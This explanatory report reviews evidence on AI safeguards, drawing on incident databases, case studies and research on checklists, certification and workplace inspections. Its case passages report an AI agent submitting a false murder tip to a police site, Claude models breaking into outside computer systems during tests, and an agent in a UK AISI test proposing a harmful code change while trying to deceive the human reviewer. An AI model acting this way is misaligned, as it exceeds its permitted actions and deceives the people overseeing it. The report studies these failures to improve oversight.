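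The first two stages can rule out frequent errors but not rare ones. If physicians find no serious error in 100 prescriptions, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per cent. After 500 prescriptions without one, it could still be as high as about 0.6 per cent. If one prescription in 1,000 caused serious harm, there would be a 61 per cent chance of seeing no such case among the first 500 patients. This much evidence may be acceptable for acne creams, but it would be far too little for drugs that can be fatal.

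The pilot will also record how often physicians overrule the application, but this rate will be easy to misread. If physicians change 2 per cent of the prescriptions, the application may be very good, or the physicians may be approving prescriptions as readily as programmers approve commands. Nolla Health or the state could test which explanation is right by inserting a few prescriptions with deliberate errors during the first stage, when physicians must still approve prescriptions before patients receive them.

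Comparing the application with doctors would be more useful still. The reviewing physicians could review a mix of prescriptions from the application and from ordinary appointments, without knowing which were which. If they objected to 4 per cent of the application's prescriptions and 6 per cent of the doctors', the application would look at least as good as the care it replaces. After three months, researchers could also ask both groups of patients about side effects and whether their skin had improved.

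A rule that loosens the checks after a fixed number of patients could do so at patient 101 even if physicians had corrected 20 of the first 100 prescriptions, unless the state also requires good results. A better rule would set a maximum error rate for each stage in advance and restore the earlier checks if the application exceeded it or the company changed the underlying model.

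## Incident reports: what failures reveal about the safeguards in place

An incident report covers a single failure, sometimes in enough detail to work out which safeguards were in place, who noticed the problem and how long that took. Operating records rarely include explanations of individual decisions, though they cover thousands of them. Public databases collect incident reports, but their rules for inclusion limit what readers can learn about safeguards.

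### How the databases collect cases

The AI Incident Database relies on people to submit news articles, court filings and other public documents, and on editors to decide whether each document describes a new event. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) requires each entry to involve a specific event, some harm or near harm, and an AI system without which the harm probably would not have happened in the same way. The database records public allegations without judging whether they are true.

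The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, uses software to track AI incidents. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day. Language models sort the AI-related events into incidents, which caused harm; hazards, which could plausibly have led to harm; and unrelated events. The monitor adds articles to an entry for only four days after the event first appears. That is enough time for the first news stories, but most investigations take longer, so an entry may never include the reason a safeguard failed.

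A third collection, AIAAIC, covers incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation. All three collections depend on publicity. The AI Incident Database describes its contents as "public incidents", and its early entries came largely from the first three pages of Google results. The collections are therefore more likely to include failures that leave a public trace, such as invented court citations, than unfair scores that job applicants never see. Even for published cases, *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) lists uncertainty about the cause, the extent of the harm and the technical details among the problems editors face.

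### Harms that a safeguard prevented

The biggest gap in incident reports is in cases where harm was prevented. An event counts as near harm under the guide by Atherton and McGregor only if something outside the AI system prevented the harm. An event qualifies if a worker cuts the power to a robot that is moving dangerously, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down, because the safeguard was built in. Editors also normally leave out errors that never got beyond testing or a private draft.

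These rules make sense for a record of harm, but they make the database unsuitable for comparing safeguards. The database includes built-in shutdowns mainly when they fail, but it can include a passer-by's intervention even when it succeeds. Counting the rescues might therefore make passers-by seem more reliable than automatic shutdowns. Routine human review is probably missing too, because the guide treats operators and workflows as possible parts of an AI system. For example, a recruiter who corrects a bad score at work is unlikely to produce an entry.

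Incident databases record the failures of human review but not its successes, so the number of entries doesn't show how well reviewers perform. For example, two insurers' chatbots might each draft 1,000 seriously wrong answers a year. If staff at the first insurer stop 950 of them and staff at the second stop 500, then 50 and 500 wrong answers reach customers. If one in 50 of those gets into the news, the databases gain one entry from the first insurer and ten from the second. All 11 entries are failures, although staff stopped 1,450 of the 2,000 wrong answers. If the first insurer had ten times as many customers, and so 10,000 wrong drafts, both insurers would have ten entries and their reviewers would look equally good.

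Amsterdam's cancelled welfare model is a rare example of a prevented harm with a detailed public history, and it took journalists to reconstruct it.

### What organisations do after an incident

In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) studied responses to incidents using 9,705 entries from the three databases. They represented each entry by one news article. Some events appear in more than one database, so there are fewer separate events than entries.

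A language model, GPT-5-mini, listed the steps that anyone had reportedly taken after the incident in each article. It found at least one step in 6,902 articles. A formatting fault eliminated nine of these, and the model gave each of the remaining 6,893 entries up to five labels. The labels came from 23 subcategories that Saeri and colleagues at MIT had derived from framework documents, plus nine that Popchanovska and colleagues added. Seven of the nine form four new categories.

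| New category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective and restrictive actions | Switching off or limiting a system | OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy in 2023 |
| Legal, regulatory and enforcement actions | Lawsuits, investigations, orders and fines | Italy's data protection authority had ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data |
| Financial, economic and market controls | Compensation, refunds and removal from sale | Air Canada had to compensate a passenger for a refund policy its chatbot had invented |
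| Avoidance and denial | Rejecting responsibility or refusing to act | A company replies that it obeyed the law and keeps the system running |

The researchers included denial only to describe how organisations behave, not as a safeguard. Denial appears in 3 to 4 per cent of the classified entries. The true share is probably higher, because an organisation that stays silent seldom gets an article written about it.

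The nine added subcategories account for 36.9 per cent of the labels in the AI Incident Database, 37.1 per cent in AIAAIC and 41.9 per cent in the OECD monitor. These figures do not measure the share of useful measures that the frameworks overlook. Two of the nine subcategories belong to old categories, including incident investigation, the most common added label. Without those two, the share falls to between 21 and 29 per cent. Some of the remaining labels overlap with the earlier list, which already mentioned emergency shutdowns. Journalists are also more likely to hear about a lawsuit than about a software fix, so news articles exaggerate the share of legal responses.

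Individual labels are less reliable than the totals. Two people labelled 300 of the entries and chose exactly the same set of labels for only 27 per cent of them. The model's labels matched each person's more often than the two people's labels matched each other, which suggests that the categories are hard to tell apart, not that the model did badly.

Popchanovska and colleagues say that their categories record which responses the press reported, "not whether those responses reduced harm, prevented recurrence, or improved recovery". Some of the responses may be promises that the companies never kept. The study also can't show which safeguards were already in place when an incident happened, because the researchers told the model to ignore earlier measures, so that information has to come from individual cases.

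### A false murder tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026 Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model filled in the site's tip form and indicated that it might have information about a case. The police later found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them.

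The model's own training should have been the first safeguard, but it did not make the model stop before sending the form. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several kinds of unintended action, including the submission of sensitive forms. The instructions were another possible safeguard. A Korean summary of that report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), adds that clearer limits on targets, permitted actions and network access might have prevented some of the failures. Anthropic also notes that users give agents vague tasks every day, so clear instructions can't be the only protection.

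The spam check worked without anyone needing to know that the sender was an AI model. But its success is weak evidence that such checks are enough. A tip with a plausible name and a few correct details from the case might have got through, and a stricter check might discard tips from real witnesses.

Anthropic took 81 days to find the model's false tip and notify the police, which it did on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) relays the police's complaint that they heard nothing for months. The delay did little damage this time, but if the tip had got past the spam check, detectives could have followed it for 11 weeks before learning that it was false.

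Such incidents are difficult to find in old records, even for the company that owns them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers more serious cases, in which Claude models got into other organisations' computer systems during tests. The company's first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. The company missed a fourth, from January 2026, because it had overlooked a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Staff found these transcripts in August while gathering material for an outside evaluator. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no further cases of similar severity.

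After the form submissions and similar cases, Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it had checked its security and monitoring. This protects outsiders without relying on the model's judgement, as the product safety order recommends. It isn't an option for most customers, who buy agents so that they can use the internet.

### A consultancy report with invented sources

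In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the computer system behind a set of welfare rules. The final report, dated 4 July 2025, cited books and articles that don't exist. Fortune (2025) reports that it also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

Letters that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations released under freedom of information law show that it had approved the use of specific AI tools to analyse computer code. Deloitte staff also used generative AI to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations, and the firm acknowledged that this had probably contributed to the errors. The letters also show that Deloitte had an internal policy on telling clients about AI use, but its staff didn't follow it.

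Following the policy would not have corrected any footnotes, though it might have prompted the department to check some of them. The missing safeguard was a check of the sources. Neither Deloitte nor the department looked up even a small sample of the references before the report went on the department's website. One non-existent book appears on five pages, so such a check would have had a fair chance of finding it.

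As with many fabricated court citations, an outsider found the errors. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, alerted the media, and a journalist sent questions to the department on 22 August, 49 days after the date on the report. One of the supposed authors had confirmed that she never wrote the two books attributed to her. Catching errors this way depends on a reader who knows the field well enough to be surprised by a title, and many consultants' reports probably never have such a reader.

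The department then had trouble establishing the cause. Deloitte apologised for the errors at once, but the department complained that nobody had told it about the role of AI, although Deloitte had told the Department of Finance that it had disclosed this to the department. An organisation that learns only that some citations are wrong can correct them, but it also needs to know how the errors arose to prevent a repeat.

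Deloitte sent a corrected version of the report on 26 September and stood by its findings and recommendations. CFO Dive reports that Deloitte refunded more than A$97,000, roughly 22 per cent of a contract originally worth about A$440,000. The refund and the revised report are public, but neither shows whether Deloitte's staff now check their sources.

### A harmful code change that a reviewer refused

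The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests what the most capable models can do, including in cybersecurity. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 test in which AI agents acted against real people and organisations without permission in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent proposed a harmful change to a public software project and tried to deceive the person reviewing it. The reviewer rejected the change, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

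AISI had deliberately weakened two of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse and left internet access open. It also had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. Its general security monitoring raised an alert on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. That was a fast response, but three days is a long time for an agent that can act in seconds to go undetected.

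Human review clearly succeeded here, whereas testers in Anthropic's experiment refused only 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands. Differences between the two situations probably matter. The testers were approving commands from an agent that was working for them, and refusing would have interrupted their work. The reviewer was considering a stranger's proposal, knew the project, and could leave it unchanged without losing anything. An employer who wants similar results might try to recreate the reviewer's conditions, for example by giving the decision to someone who isn't waiting for the agent's work.

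AISI calls the margin between failure and success "narrow" in several cases because it depended on people's vigilance rather than a technical barrier. It plans to restrict internet access more tightly and add monitoring that can block actions during a test. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, because the test conditions were unusual and some tasks contained mistakes that made them harder to solve as intended.

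### From single cases to rates

A single case can disprove a claim that a safeguard always works or never does. The Deloitte case shows that staff can ignore their firm's policy on AI use on an important project, and the AISI case shows that a reviewer can stop a harmful change even when an agent tries to deceive them. Cases are also useful for showing how something went wrong, which surveys and override counts usually miss.

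| Case | What failed or was missing | What stopped or exposed the problem | Time until discovery or notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police tip | The model did not stop before sending | The site's spam check | 81 days until the police knew |
| Deloitte report | Staff did not follow policy or check sources | An academic who knew the literature | 49 days until the journalist's questions |
| Code change | Filters off, no live monitoring of the test | The project's reviewer, then AISI's security monitoring | 3 days until the alert |

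In all three cases, someone or something outside the organisation using the AI helped to stop or expose the problem. This pattern could come from the way cases become public, so it doesn't show that internal safeguards are worse than external ones. If a Deloitte manager had found the invented books in June, no journalist would have written about them.

A single case also cannot show how often a safeguard works. Even if reviewers stopped only 5 per cent of harmful changes, any particular harmful change would have a 5 per cent chance of being stopped, so one success is compatible with almost any success rate. This calculation assumes a randomly chosen case, but AISI published this one because it was alarming.

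Some incident reports are more informative because they show what share of all cases failed. In one case that Popchanovska and colleagues trace, the technology website CNET assured readers that a human editor checked its AI-written articles, then had to correct more than half of them. This figure is good evidence that the editing was inadequate, because it covers all the AI-written articles and not just the worst one. It doesn't show what share of the errors the editors caught, since they may have fixed many others before publication.

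A department that buys consultants' reports could estimate how often invented sources get past a firm's own checks by looking up ten randomly chosen references in each of the next 100 reports. This would take little work, and it would also cover reports that no academic happens to read.

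## Results from other fields that use the same measures

Guidance frameworks for AI borrow many of their measures from older fields. Surgical teams use checklists, factories hold certificates for their management systems, and labour inspectors visit workplaces. Researchers in these fields have measured deaths, injuries and pollution, so their results give some idea of what similar measures might achieve for AI.

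### Surgical checklists

*Systematic review of safety checklists for use by medical care teams* describes a 2009 study by Haynes and colleagues of the World Health Organization's (WHO) surgical checklist. Surgical teams use the 19-item list to confirm points such as the patient's identity before operating. The study compared complications before and after eight hospitals in eight countries introduced the list. Deaths in hospital fell by almost half. The WHO estimated that worldwide use could prevent at least 500,000 deaths a year, and the British health service started a national programme within weeks.

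From July 2010, the Canadian province of Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical safety checklist. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, used this policy to test checklists in ordinary hospitals. They compared three months of operations before each hospital introduced the checklist with three months after, covering more than 200,000 operations.

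| | Eight hospitals, 2009 study | 101 Ontario hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, before and after | 1.5% → 0.8% | 0.71% → 0.65% |
| Complications, before and after | 11.0% → 7.0% | 3.86% → 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. The odds of death fell by 9 per cent, with an uncertainty range from a 20 per cent fall to a 3 per cent rise. The checklist may therefore have saved some lives (about 64 in the three months, if the fall was real), but it almost certainly didn't halve deaths. Ontario's low starting death rate doesn't explain the difference, because the rate among patients who stayed overnight started higher, at 1.71 per cent, and still fell only to 1.58 per cent.

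One possible explanation is that staff ticked the boxes without doing the checks. Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98 per cent of operations after June 2010, but they were reporting on themselves. Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health doubted such figures in an editorial, covered in The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. At a Dutch hospital that made the checklist compulsory, staff fully completed it for only 39 per cent of operations. The odds of death there fell sharply for patients with a complete checklist but did not fall for the others. Selection probably explains much of this difference, since a team may skip the checklist when a patient is bleeding heavily and already more likely to die.

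The 2009 result may also overstate the checklist's effect, because the study had no comparison hospitals and staff who know that researchers are watching may take more care. Published successes can be due to chance, too. Among 101 Ontario hospitals, six had significantly fewer complications after introducing the checklist and three had significantly more. About five would show a significant change by chance alone, and a hospital that improved is more likely to publish its results.

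Urbach and colleagues note that, apart from the 2009 study, the studies with large effects combined the checklist with extensive team training or used a much longer set of checks. Ontario didn't require formal team training, although 97 of the 101 hospitals ran an educational programme or made some other special effort. Training does not guarantee better outcomes, however. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, includes an American study in which hospital staff received team training, monitoring and coaching. Infections after bowel surgery fell by half, but deaths and the overall infection rate hardly changed.

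### Certified management systems

ISO 14001 is a standard for managing an organisation's environmental effects. Like ISO/IEC 42001 for AI, it requires policies, targets and regular reviews, and outside auditors certify the management system without requiring any particular result. More than 300,000 organisations held a certificate by 2014.

Boiral, Guillaumie and colleagues (2017), in *Adoption and outcomes of ISO 14001*, reviewed 94 papers on the standard. They found many contradictory results and complained that similar methods tend to produce "quite predictable and optimistic results". Many researchers simply asked managers whether their certified company had improved.

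Measured outcomes are less encouraging. *Greener standards, cleaner production?* (2025) lists 16 earlier studies that used figures on emissions, energy or waste. Eight reported improvements, six found no significant difference, and two had mixed results. Two of the largest reached different results using the same American register of toxic emissions. One found that, among 3,709 factories, certified ones reduced their emissions more than others, while the other, which covered 7,899 factories, found no significant link between certification and better performance.

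The 2025 study followed 512 multinational companies and found that those with more certified sites used less energy per unit of sales. Its estimates imply that a company that went from having no certified sites to certifying all of them would cut this figure by about 16 per cent in the first year and eventually by more than 99 per cent, which is not believable. Simpler models of the same data mostly showed no significant link. The researchers argue, fairly, that these models don't account for how slowly energy use changes, but they describe their own results as associations, not proof of cause.

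Yin and Schmeidler (2009) suggest that the findings are inconsistent because companies implement the standard so differently. One of the six studies that found no significant difference supports this. It covered 72 American sites, and those that had implemented the standard thoroughly had better environmental performance than uncertified sites, while the other certified sites did not. Thorough sites may also have better managers, so this doesn't show that thoroughness alone made the difference.

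Certification has a similarly uncertain effect on injuries. Levine and Toffel (2008), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, studied nearly 1,000 Californian companies, some of which had adopted the quality management standard ISO 9001. Injury rates fell slightly at the adopters, but the total cost of injuries did not. ISO 9001 isn't mainly about safety, so the workplace safety standard OHSAS 18001 is a better test.

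Two 2024 studies of OHSAS 18001 reached different conclusions. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, found that American workplaces with fewer injuries were more likely to seek certification, and estimated that certification reduced injuries and illnesses by a further 20 per cent. Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work*, compared 805 Danish workplaces that adopted a certified system with 12,297 that did not. The adopters' risk of severe accidents was already 14 per cent lower two years before certification and 15 per cent lower three years afterwards.

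The Danish workplaces may have been safer all along, or they may have improved while preparing for the audit. In the second case, certification would have worked, but a comparison that starts on the certification date would not show the benefit.

Both studies suggest that a certificate can be a sign of a safer workplace, whether or not it makes the workplace safer. If the same holds for ISO/IEC 42001, a hospital choosing between two AI suppliers could reasonably prefer the certified one. A government that required every supplier to be certified might achieve much less, because careless companies would then have certificates too.

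### Randomly chosen inspections

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency randomly chose some firms in dangerous industries to inspect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar firms that the agency had not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4 per cent more at the inspected firms, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 per cent more. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment or sales.

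In testimony to Congress with the same title, Levine (2012) explained why the researchers didn't use the injury logs that firms keep for inspectors. Inspectors often find these logs incomplete and order firms to improve them, so recorded injuries can rise after a visit even if the workplace has become safer. In the late 1980s, regulators fined a few large factories millions of dollars for poor records, and the injury rates reported by very large factories then more than doubled. The researchers used insurance claims instead, because inspections don't change the reasons for filing a claim.

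Levine's description of the study as a randomised trial is a little generous, because the researchers didn't know which firms had been in the draw and had to choose the comparison group themselves. The US Department of Labor's review of the study rates the evidence as moderate.

In a federal programme, researchers solved this problem because they knew which workplaces had entered its lottery. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* summarises the analysis they had specified in advance. The same team published a later estimate in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023). *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections* (Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues, 2026) combined results from Europe and North America.

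| Evidence | Comparison | Fall in injuries |
|---|---|---|
| California | 409 randomly chosen firms and 409 similar firms | 9.4% |
| Federal programme, planned analysis | Lottery among 13,251 workplaces | 3% in serious injuries (p = 0.07) |
| Federal programme, later estimate | Inspections allocated at random, five years of results | 9% in serious injuries |
| Combined studies | Inspected and uninspected workplaces, mostly not chosen at random | 25% |

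The 3 per cent figure probably understates the effect of a visit, because inspectors reached only about 80 per cent of the workplaces they had drawn and also visited 24 per cent of the others within three years. The 25 per cent figure may be too high, because inspectors often come after a bad accident, when injury rates usually fall even without a visit.

The true effect seems most likely to be between 3 and 10 per cent. This is modest, but an inspection cost the federal agency only about $3,400 and, according to the planned analysis, prevented an average of 0.8 serious injuries at each workplace visited. The agency therefore spent about $4,250 per injury prevented, not counting what employers spent on improvements.

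### What distinguishes the measures that worked

*Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022) compared many kinds of measure across 100 studies. Changes to equipment and surroundings reduced injuries most, especially when workers didn't have to decide to use them. Enforcement had smaller but more consistent effects. Safety training achieved little without other measures, and there was too little evidence to judge audits and certification. Only about a third of the studies were of high quality, but the results support product safety's order of preference, which puts design first.

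Labour inspections have an advantage over Ontario's checklist figures because an outsider visits the workplace and can check the equipment as well as the paperwork. Certification auditors are also outsiders, but they mainly examine the management system, and the company has usually invited them. No study here compared inspections with certification directly, so these differences are only a plausible explanation for the more consistent results of inspections.

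Voluntary schemes can also look effective when they do nothing. Levine imagines 100 firms with average injury rates that adopt a useless safety method in order to join a government recognition scheme. Two years later, some have fewer injuries by chance, and the scheme admits only those firms. Its members now have low injury rates that fell after they adopted the method. A voluntary AI scheme that admitted only companies with few reported incidents would be misleading in the same way.

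### Why the results may not transfer to AI

The first reason for doubt is that AI applications change quickly. In California, the fall in injuries lasted at least five years, perhaps because a guard fitted to a saw tends to stay there. A supplier can replace the model behind a hiring tool overnight, and the tests, staff training and list of known errors may then all be out of date. The rules for AI are also less settled. Ziosi and colleagues say there is no stable scientific consensus on how to manage the risks of the most capable systems, and warn that some new safety practices may undermine established ones.

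Environmental impact assessment is older than AI impact assessment, and its predictions can be easier to check. Planners can predict how much noise a new motorway will cause at a particular house, and anyone can measure it once the road opens. The road will still be in the same place ten years later. A team assessing a chatbot has to predict what people will ask it, and both the product and its users may have changed by the time anyone checks.

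People harmed by AI are also harder to identify. A worker who loses a finger knows it and can file a claim. The employer pays through insurance, lost production and the cost of training a replacement, so it has a financial reason to keep safety measures in place after the inspector leaves. An applicant who wrongly gets a low score from a hiring tool usually never finds out, and the employer pays nothing. Without that incentive, improvements in how employers use AI may not last as long as the workplace safety improvements in California did.

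No one counts most of the harms from AI misuse either. Researchers could test checklists because hospitals record deaths, and they could test workplace inspections because insurers record claims. Such records can also help regulators prevent harm. Johnson and colleagues calculate that the federal agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries if it had used better predictions of where inspections would help most. By their estimate, inspecting the workplaces where it expected the most injuries would have prevented nearly as many. An AI regulator without comparable records would have to choose its inspections largely by guesswork or by complaints, and relying on complaints worked badly in New York.

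Deliberate misuse differs most from the problems in older fields such as surgery and machine safety, because a fraudster looks for a way around the safeguard and may eventually find one. A filter could therefore work well in its first month and badly in its sixth, even if nobody changed it. Experience with bank fraud or computer security would probably be a better guide to this kind of misuse.

These objections apply less to accidental misuse by staff. A nurse with a checklist and a recruiter with a list of scores are both under time pressure and can tick a box without looking. Design changes may work better in AI than in factories, because a designer can remove a risky feature for every customer at once, while each factory has to fit its own guards.

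The disappointing results probably apply to AI more readily than the good ones. Ontario's hospitals reported almost perfect compliance without a clear fall in deaths, and the likely causes, such as hurried staff and self-reported figures, have little to do with surgery. If a company's AI checks were equally ineffective, the failure would be harder to notice, because nobody would have a count of deaths to compare with the reported compliance.
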